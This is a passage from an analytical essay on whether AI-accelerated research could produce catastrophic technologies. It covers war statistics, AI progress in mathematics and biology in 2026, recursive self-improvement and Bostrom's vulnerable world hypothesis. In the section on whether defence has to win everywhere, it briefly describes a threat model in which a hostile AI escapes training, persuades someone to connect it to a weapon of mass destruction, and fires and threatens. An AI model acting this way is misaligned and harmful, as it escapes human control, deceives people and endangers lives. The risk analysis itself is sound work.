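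All these numbers are far below Bostrom's threshold. A catastrophe that killed 15% of the world's people in one year would have a death rate of 15,000 per 100,000, which is 75 times the peak of the Second World War. Six centuries of data contain nothing close to that, so they provide a good deal of evidence about ordinary wars but very little about how likely such a catastrophe is.

### Castles, cannon and encryption

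Tabarrok's title overstates his evidence, because technology has clearly shifted the balance in particular contests. Stewart's list begins with castles, which favoured defenders until cannon could knock them down. In the First World War, machine guns and barbed wire favoured defenders again, but tanks helped attackers break through.

Encryption is an even clearer example, and it favours defenders. Schneier (2026) explains the mathematics in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so adding one bit doubles the work of an attacker who has to try them all but adds only slightly to the work of the person using the key. Going from 64 bits to 128 roughly doubles the defender's work but multiplies the attacker's by 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion.

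In the Second World War, codebreakers could read German Enigma messages. Today anyone can download free software whose encryption no government is known to be able to break. Attackers still get in by stealing passwords or exploiting flaws elsewhere in the system. Schneier describes the rest of computer security as a fast arms race in which the advantage can shift overnight.

Tabarrok mentions encryption as one of the great changes through which computer security stayed stable. But people moved their banking and shopping online because encryption made it safe enough. Without it they would have put much less wealth online, and the share of it lost to criminals might have been about the same. The rate of loss can therefore stay steady even when the balance between attackers and defenders shifts a great deal, because people decide how much to expose.

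Tabarrok gave a good general answer to such cases in 2024, which is that defenders can afford to spend more on stopping an attack when it threatens to destroy more. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, he noted, but predicting a wave of assassinations would have been a mistake, because the Secret Service bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any countermeasure that costs less than the carriers it would otherwise lose.

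This explains how the damage can stay roughly constant while the balance shifts a great deal, but on this account the balance does still shift. The explanation also works only if a countermeasure exists that costs less than the loss, and if defenders have time to build it. If premises 2 and 3 are true, these conditions don't hold, so refuting those premises would take further evidence. Another commenter on Tabarrok's original post credited the Mongols with an advantage in logistics that lasted 60 years, and the eventual return to equilibrium did not help the cities that fell in the meantime.

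Conflict between states may also be the wrong measure. A third commenter, Marcel D, observed that rapid-firing guns have greatly increased how many people one person can kill in a given time. The balance between a lone attacker and a crowd could have shifted far toward the attacker even if the balance between armies has not changed.

### The record that only survivors can read

If humanity had died out, nobody would be here to study its history. Anyone who consults the historical record will therefore find no human extinction in it, whether the danger was large or small. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the way people come to make an observation rules out some possible results.

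The effect is strong for extinction and much weaker for catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. If a war in 1700 had killed 15% of the world's people, the survivors would have left records of it, so the absence of any such war since 1400 is real evidence. A smaller distortion remains for peoples whom others destroyed, because they left fewer records and many of them lived in the regions that Brecke's catalogue covers worst.

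Tabarrok could reply that a world full of dangerous swings towards attackers should also have produced many middling disasters, which plenty of people would have survived to record. Gwern's comment points to the weakness in this reply, which is that some weapons cause no middling disasters because nobody uses them until someone uses them on a huge scale. Billions of people have lived without destroying the world, but Gwern estimates that fewer than ten actors have ever been in a position to consider building the worst nuclear weapons, which is a very small sample.

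An incident during the Cuban missile crisis suggests how much may have depended on individuals. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Vasili Arkhipov, the chief of staff of its group of four submarines, happened to be aboard. By one officer's account, the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo, and Arkhipov helped talk him out of it. Others who took part doubt that the captain came so close to firing.

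On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the satellite system showed five incoming American missiles. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and reported a false alarm. Sunlight on clouds had apparently triggered the warning. If he had passed it on as genuine, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and their radars would have detected no missiles.

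These incidents can support either view. Both men held back for reasons on the list of restraints. They did not want a nuclear war and could see what one would mean. On one view, people in such posts usually have the same reasons, so the world's stability was not just luck. On the other, the world was lucky, because a more frightened captain or a more obedient duty officer could have started a war.

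The absence of a nuclear war so far makes a very high risk unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one. Suppose the Cold War had ten close calls and each had an even chance of ending in nuclear war. The chance of getting through all ten would be 1 in 1,024, so there were probably not ten moments that dangerous. The United States and Russia (formerly the Soviet Union) have both had the bomb for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one until now would be 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%. At 3% a year it would be about 10%. A risk of 1% a year is therefore quite compatible with what happened, and over the next century it would give a 63% chance of at least one nuclear war.

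Research on wars in general supports the same conclusion. Grilo quotes a 2018 paper by Clauset, who modelled wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend. The long peace may well have real causes, but its length alone does not prove it.

### What "mildly offence-dominant" can mean

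The word "mildly" fits how often attacks happen, because few of the people who could attack do so, but it does not fit the ratio of costs, which is enormous between a missile and a city and large even between a murderer and a stranger. The phrase therefore combines two measures that people often confuse, the cost of doing damage and the frequency of attack. It is a fair description of today's world if it means that attack is much cheaper than defence in some domains and that restraint has so far prevented the worst attacks.

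In a world like that, the risk of catastrophe is sensitive to the number of people who could attack. Suppose ten actors are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in any year. The expected rate is then about one catastrophe every thousand years. With 10,000 such actors, each no more violent than the original ten, it would be about one a year.

A reliable defence does not have this problem, because it stops the ten-thousandth attacker as well as the first. But not every defence works this way. Chris Said, also commenting on Tabarrok's post, noted that hundreds of engineered viruses might require hundreds of vaccines, and people would not want to take them all.

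Restraint can also fail because of mistaken beliefs. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera argues that states that think offence is strong will act accordingly, even when they are wrong. Deterrence, unlike a wall, works only if the enemy believes that the victim can and will retaliate.

Restraint does have advantages over defence. Someone who does not want to kill thousands of people will not do it with any weapon, including one not yet invented. A defence usually works against only one kind of attack, and an attacker may find a way round it. New defences can even weaken restraint, because a state that believes it can block retaliation has less reason to fear it. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* cites anti-ballistic missiles as a defensive technology that can be highly destabilising.

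So restraint protects better against new kinds of weapon, while defence protects better against a growing number of attackers. A world that relies on restraint can be fairly safe while very few people can do catastrophic harm. It becomes fragile if that number grows quickly, as it might if AI supplied the skills that groups like Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

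## Whether AI will speed up science in every field

AI could enable more people to cause a catastrophe by spreading existing skills or by speeding up the research that leads to new weapons. Premise 1 of the argument from acceleration is about faster research. The evidence from 2026 supports this premise well for mathematics and software, but in biology the evidence is early and disputed.

### How AI could accelerate research

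AI could speed up science most directly by adding research labour. It takes more than twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, whereas a company with an AI system capable of doing research could run as many copies of it as its computers allow.

AI can also replace slow laboratory work with calculation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that this was in some ways equivalent to millions of researcher-years of experimental work.

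AI can also speed up design. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how two of the company's models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human help after the first prompt. More than 20% of the designs worked, though the success rate ranged from zero to 90% across targets. Scientists had already studied many of these targets extensively, so the results may be worse on unfamiliar ones.

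Robots could run experiments day and night while an AI system chose what to test next. AI could also improve AI itself, which would strengthen all the other effects.

### A century in a decade

Will MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse argue that these effects would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. But in March 2025 they estimated that each year the computing power for running AI systems was growing 2.5-fold and the cost of running a system of a given ability was falling tenfold. At those rates, companies could run 25 times as many equally capable systems each year.

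They describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human effort, based on growth rates of 2,400% and 4% a year. The gap is smaller if we compare doubling times. AI effort doubles about every two and a half months at these rates and human effort about every 18 years, so AI effort doubles roughly 80 times as often.

This growth makes little difference while AI does only a tiny share of the world's research, but it would matter a great deal once AI could do as much as all human researchers combined. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort then grows fivefold a year for ten years, or about ten-million-fold in total.

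Ten times the progress takes far more than ten times the effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow at least 600-fold. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, the growth in research effort exceeds the resulting 10,000-fold requirement by a factor of a thousand.

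The conclusion depends on AI matching human researchers, companies devoting a significant share of it to research, and governments not agreeing to slow it down. It also depends on extra thinking making up for a shortage of experiments, which is the most doubtful assumption.

AI researchers were already divided about such an acceleration before the evidence of 2026. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked what would happen once machines could outperform people at all work. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point and an 80% chance within thirty. These medians had not changed since 2016.

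### What faster thinking cannot shorten

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which researchers spend five thinking and five waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking infinitely fast, the project would still take five years. In general, if a share *f* of the time is fixed and AI makes the rest *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

| Share of time that is fixed | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is infinitely fast |
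|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 100 |

To finish a project ten times faster, AI would have to eliminate 90% of the time it takes. In many fields this would be difficult for five reasons:

- **Fixed time.** Cells divide at their own rate, and a trial of a drug's effects over five years takes five years.
- **Scarce equipment.** Physicists have to share a few large particle accelerators, and a better idea does not produce another one.
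- **Tacit skill.** Much laboratory technique is know-how that people acquire by practice and rarely write down, so an AI system may not be able to learn it from text or explain it to a beginner.
- **Regulation.** Ethics committees, safety trials and permits have their own timetables.
- **Diffusion.** Laboratories and companies have to change how they work before they can make full use of a new tool.

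MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will slow progress, but they doubt that these limits will prevent a century of progress in a decade. One reason is that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most informative experiments. It could also reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. These methods would reduce the share of a project's time that faster thinking can't shorten. But if half the time stays fixed, increasing the thinking 10,000-fold or ten-million-fold halves the project's length either way. Their extra factor of ten is therefore enough only if thinking can replace most of the waiting.

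They also expect people and eventually robots to run more experiments in parallel. The calculation above applies to a single project, but a field that ran ten times as many projects at once could produce ten times as many results a year. But it would need far more equipment and technicians, and parallel work helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Their other main reply is that average progress doesn't depend on the slowest fields. Even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could supply the century of progress. This may be true, but it gives little support to premise 1. That premise is about most technology lines, and a great advance in theoretical economics, for example, would not help anyone build a missile.

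### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is close to the ideal case for AI, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, written largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results.

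According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of the company's chatbot. The rise from one result to hundreds within five months is striking, although OpenAI chose which problems to try and which answers to publish.

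Some of the results are wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some of the other proofs to contain possibly serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how reliable the model is or which kinds of problem it can't solve.

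People can become the bottleneck even in mathematics. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If each of the 372 groups took two weeks to check, one expert would need 14 years to check them all. More proofs in Lean would reduce that work, but mathematicians would still have to confirm that the formal statements match the claims and decide which results matter.

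### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unusual enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system shares some features with CRISPR, which scientists use to edit genes. Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on their own, searched genetic data for 21 hours. Anthropic said such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

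Anthropic's claim to novelty was fairly narrow. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* explains that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and that the company's claimed contribution was to notice a repeating pattern of DNA beside it.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even this. He says his group had studied the system for four years without publishing, and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for other work. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on those findings. Anthropic said in a statement that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them (quoted in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The Irish Times, 2026).

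If Claude had already seen the answer, it spent the 21 hours recovering a known result, which is much less impressive than making a discovery. There is no public evidence of this. Even if Claude found the pattern independently, nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Biologists must find out through laboratory experiments, which a faster database search doesn't shorten.

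### Can AI do AI research?

AI research could affect every other field, because better AI would give them all better tools. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this research AI can already do. The team gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the results.

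They rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research design.

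Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. Repeating the test on one paper with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar failures. The result shows what agents could do in mid-2026 and may not hold for long. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models.

One likely reason AI could solve open problems in mathematics but not write an acceptable conference paper is that a proof has a definite standard of success, while the agents writing papers had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question. Agents have already beaten human experts at some AI research tasks with a clear score, such as training a small language model faster. Whether AI speeds up a field may therefore depend on how easily someone can check the work, as well as on whether the work requires a laboratory.

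### Whether the improvement sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without doing all of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that its engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also cites the company's self-assessed productivity gain of roughly fourfold. Technical workers surveyed separately by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. None of these figures directly measures the pace of AI progress, since engineers can write much more code without making discoveries any faster.

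Cunningham and his co-authors ask whether the feedback is strong enough for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. The growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms divided by the growth in research effort. They take this to be about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
2. The increase in research productivity when AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Their estimate is about 9%, or 0.09.
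3. The number of points AI gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. They put this at about 6.5.

The product is about 0.6, but acceleration sustains itself only if the product exceeds 1. That would require each point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. On these numbers, AI progress would gradually slow if companies stopped adding people and computing power.

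The estimate is rough, and its authors think the 9% figure has been rising. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The speed of recent progress can't settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback.

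AI research has physical limits of its own. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. If new ideas need large experiments to test them, a shortage of chips will hold back even an unlimited supply of AI researchers. Progress can also stall when AI improves only one part of the process. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed.

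Other economists find that such limits may not be decisive. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy in which AI does all software research and automates 5% of research elsewhere, and growth became infinite within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result is best read as a sign of very strong feedback in the model. The simulation also assumes full automation of software research, which the agents in the Kirgis study were far from achieving.

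Even if AI began to accelerate itself, other sciences might not keep up. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at optimising code without becoming much better at, say, growing cells. A self-sustaining acceleration in AI would therefore make premise 1 more plausible but would not prove it.

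### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the Kirgis study, expect AI to change the world over decades. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare it to electricity, which transformed industry slowly. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged their buildings and production lines around many small motors, which took about forty years.

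They separate progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and the adoption of those products. A new model can appear every few months, but organisations still have to find reliable uses for it, retrain staff and change their rules. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. Developers also need experience from real use to make a product reliable, and they can't gather it much faster than cautious customers allow. Self-driving cars took many years to move from impressive demonstrations to regular service in a few cities.

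This is a good argument against expecting the whole economy to change within a few years, but it is weaker against premise 1. A research group can adopt a new tool much faster than a hospital system can, and a dangerous technology doesn't have to spread through the economy before someone can use it. But Narayanan and Kapoor's point about real-world experience still applies to research, because a laboratory has to build and test a design to find out whether it works, however quickly AI produced it.

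### An uneven acceleration

Research will probably speed up most in fields where people can do nearly all of it on a computer and check the results easily. Software exploitation is a good example, since an AI system can write an attack, run it against a copy of the target and try again within seconds. Mathematics is another, although people still need time to understand the results.

Virology and missile guidance are mixed cases. In virology, AI can read the literature and suggest designs quickly, but someone still has to grow the organism and test it. In missile guidance, engineers can simulate much of the software but have to build and fly the hardware. AI could still speed up research in such fields considerably, but making it ten times faster would require shortening the physical work as well.

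So premise 1 is plausible if it means that AI will speed up most technologies to some degree, but the case for a similar speed-up in all of them is weak. Progress could also be uneven within a single field and leave people exposed for longer, for example if AI sped up the design of pathogens more than the testing of vaccines.

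## Whether one dangerous technology is enough

An uneven acceleration would still be dangerous if one of the faster fields contained a weapon that nobody could afford to stop. Premise 2 is that at least one technology line contains such a weapon. Most of the technologies do not exist yet, so nobody can check this directly, and the debate relies on thought experiments and simple probability.

### The urn of inventions

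Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far through luck rather than careful policy.

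Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

Szilard could hardly have kept the secret, because he would have had to tell other physicists why they should stop publishing. A government could have banned nuclear physics, but some of the banned students would have worked out the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery too. Confiscating all the world's glass and batteries would have been nearly impossible. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and curious people would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, the authorities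 keep order through constant surveillance and on-the-spot executions. In the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns once people relearn how to make glass.

Easy nukes are impossible as far as anyone knows, but the energy released by a nuclear explosion is cheap. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, mostly because fissile material was hard to make.

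Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
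- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

His hypothesis is stronger than premise 2 about the level of risk, because it says that devastation becomes extremely likely, while the argument from acceleration needs only a marked increase in the risk. It is weaker about timing, because "at some point" could mean a thousand years from now, while the argument needs a technology that AI would bring within reach fairly soon.

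### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could devastate civilisation.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A small minority with destructive motives, using a weapon that is easy to make |
| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful states that have strong reasons to attack |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people, each doing slight damage for ordinary reasons |
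| 0 | Surprising strangelets | People who do not know that the technology is dangerous |

Whether a weapon creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to make and how much damage it does. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotonnes in a year. Most cities would probably escape destruction, so the bomb might not create a Type 1 vulnerability. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

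Type 2a doesn't require unusual motives. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and nuclear weapons were easier to destroy on the ground. Whichever side struck first would have survived fairly well, so fear alone could have started a war. For Type 2b, he imagines a world in which the emissions that might warm our planet by about 3°C would warm it by 15 or 20°C.

In the Type 0 example, a physics experiment unexpectedly starts turning ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Analysis suggests that the chance of this is negligible, but analyses can be wrong. Scientists correctly calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatonnes, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

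The argument from acceleration is mainly about Types 1 and 2a. Faster research could also bring the other two types closer, but they have no attacker, so an analysis of the offence–defence balance alone would miss them.

### How vulnerable, rather than whether

Nielsen's recipe for ruin is similar to a Type 1 vulnerability but usually more extreme. In his 2025 talk, Nielsen sets the threshold at ending humanity or killing more than 90% of people, whereas Bostrom sets it at 15%. Nielsen's candidates include engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones.

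A recipe for ruin might look absurd to anyone who lacked the relevant science. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would rarely see a fire. But once they knew enough chemistry to produce a little oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could set the sands alight, and the fire might spread across the planet. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, so the example is just an illustration.

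Nielsen accepts that there is some force in the objection that such a recipe, if simple, would have happened by accident during the billions of years of Earth's history. But chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, he points out. A person who understands the science can search for the dangerous ones directly. The objection is therefore weakest against an adversary with excellent scientific help, which advanced AI might provide.

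Nielsen also describes a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or governance. He deliberately does not make this the exact opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, because he sees a continuum between the two. For example, a technology with a 30% chance of devastating civilisation would not make devastation "extremely likely", but a world with that technology would not be friendly either.

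By 2026 Nielsen had concluded that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is. The answer can change, because a technology's danger depends on its surroundings. A virus, for example, is less destructive in a population that already has immunity. Nielsen offers no unit for measuring vulnerability, but a reasonable one would be the smallest number of people and the least money needed to cause a catastrophe.

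### The arithmetic of "at least one"

Premise 2 gets much of its appeal from the fact that one dangerous technology is enough. Suppose there are *N* technology lines and each has a chance *p* of containing one. If the lines are independent, the chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each field independently has a probability *p* of 2% of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 18% for 10 fields and 64% for 50. Someone could therefore think each of the 50 fields almost certainly safe and still expect at least one to be dangerous.

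But this depends heavily on the lines being independent. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the world is dangerous, with each line having a 10% chance of containing such a technology, and an 80% chance that it is safe, with no line containing any. The average chance per line is still 2%, but the chance that at least one line contains such a technology is very different.

| Number of lines | Independent lines | Lines that share a cause |
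|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 20% |
| 200 | 98% | 20% |

With a shared cause, the chance cannot exceed 20%, however many lines of research people explore, because a safe world has no dangerous technology to find.

The real world is probably somewhere between these cases. Scientists learn little about missile guidance by studying viruses, which is a reason to treat the dangers of the two technologies as independent. But all weapons threaten the same human bodies, cities and power grids, and the same police forces and governments have to stop them. If these targets and defenders are much stronger or weaker than people suppose, the danger from many technologies changes at once.

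The two cases also differ in what people should learn from experience. Suppose researchers had fully explored 10 of the 50 lines and found nothing catastrophic. If the lines were independent, the remaining 40 would still have a 55% chance of containing at least one catastrophic technology. If the lines shared a cause, the chance would fall to about 8%, because 10 harmless lines would be good evidence of a safe world.

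Finding one dangerous technology would have the opposite effect. It would prove that the world was of the dangerous kind, and the chance of finding at least one more in the other 49 lines would rise to 99%. It therefore matters whether nuclear weapons count as dangerous in this sense. Bostrom calls them a grey ball because they are hard to make. Someone who thinks they satisfy premise 2 and believes in a shared cause should be much more worried about future technologies.

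None of these percentages is an estimate of the real risk, because nobody knows *p*. If *p* were 0.1% rather than 2%, 50 independent lines would give only a 5% chance. *N* also depends partly on how we divide fields, since virology could count as one line or as five. Splitting a field into five should reduce the chance assigned to each part, so a long list of fields is not in itself evidence of danger.

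### Whether defence has to win everywhere

In 2025, Barten and Martin, who write about the risks of AI, put forward the strictest version of the idea that one dangerous technology is enough. They consider a hostile AI system opposed by AI systems that protect people. Under their proposed "single domain theorem", the whole defence fails if the attacker can win in one domain where winning is enough for a takeover.

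This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to show that any real domain is sufficient on its own. In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. That attack has to get past computer security, human judgement and the controls on the weapon, and the defenders can stop it at any of them.

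Defenders have to block every route to catastrophe, but they can block a route by stopping the attacker at any one of its steps. Suppose there are five routes with four steps each, and defenders have an even chance of stopping the attacker at every step. An attack by any one route then succeeds about 6% of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is 28%. If better defences stopped the attacker 80% of the time at each step, that chance would fall below 1%. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because an attacker who can beat one defence may also be good at beating the others.

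One defence can also protect against many technologies. A sprinkler works whether a match or an electrical fault started the fire. Police who infiltrate a violent group can stop it whether it plans to use a bomb or a pathogen. Bostrom goes further and claims that preventive policing based on universal surveillance, combined with effective global governance, would protect against most of the vulnerabilities he describes. If he is right, defenders do not need a separate defence against each technology, though these measures could themselves do terrible harm.

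Even where attackers need only one gap, their advantage can shrink or grow. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, notes that AI has traditionally helped cyber defenders offset this advantage by letting them do more work and respond to attacks in real time, although newer AI may help attackers more.

So the single domain theorem shows that defenders cannot make up for a complete failure on one sufficient route by doing better on the others, not that they have to be ahead in every field. A general defence such as policing has a similar weakness, because a group that the police miss goes unnoticed whatever weapon it has chosen.

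### From a possible technology to a catastrophe

A dangerous technology leads to catastrophe only if someone discovers it, builds it and uses it, and everyone else fails to contain the damage. If each of these four things had an even chance, only one dangerous technology in 16 would lead to catastrophe. For 50 independent lines of research, each with a 2% chance of containing a dangerous technology, the chance that at least one such technology exists would be about 64%, but the risk of catastrophe would be about 6%.

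AI would mainly affect the discovery and building of dangerous technology. If it raised the chance of each from 50% to 90%, the risk would rise from 6% to about 18%, though some of that increase might only reflect AI hastening harm that would have happened anyway.

The steps provide much less protection if the technology is easy to use. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that nothing can deter. In a world of about eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people. If nearly anyone could make the weapon, some of these people almost certainly would.

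Reducing their number would help little. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person, ten, a hundred or many more to devastate civilisation with a future weapon, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving their number prevents devastation only if the number required lies between the old total and half of it, a range of about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the possibilities span three to six orders of magnitude, halving reduces the risk by only 5–10%, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

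The steps matter far more for technologies that are hard to build. People have discovered, built and used nuclear weapons, but restraints such as the scarcity of fissile material have so far prevented a catastrophe. One dangerous technology is therefore enough to cause a catastrophe only if such restraints fail.

### Hanson's doubts

In his 2018 blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. He noted that many people in the technology world believed small groups were becoming able to do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs and computers. He was sceptical because he had never seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these.

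Hanson quotes two people who support his view. The writer Kevin Kelly claimed in 2012 that one person working alone could kill no more people than they could have 2,000 years ago. In 2018 Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, plotted an index of the theoretical lethality of weapons, which rose at an accelerating rate up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons scored about the same as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

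Kelly's claim is hard to test. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner and killed the other 149 people on board, but an arsonist in an ancient city might have killed as many. Measures based on cost can also mislead because, as one of Hanson's commenters pointed out, thieves do not pay to develop the weapons they steal. Someone who misused an AI system would likewise not have to pay for the research behind it.

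The lack of a trend is good evidence against the claim that small groups have been growing steadily more dangerous. It is weaker evidence about black balls, because a graph of destructive power in the easy-nukes story would have looked normal until someone made the discovery. It is still some evidence, because if the dangers of different technologies share a cause, a long record of invention without any rise in the harm small groups can do makes a dangerous world less likely.

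Nielsen concedes that Bostrom's hypothesis cannot be tested in the usual sense, because it covers every technology people might ever develop. He thinks knowledge of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can still make it more or less plausible, but that people's judgements depend a good deal on their training. An economist and a computer security expert may have very different intuitions about what nature allows. These differences are a reason to distrust strong confidence on either side.

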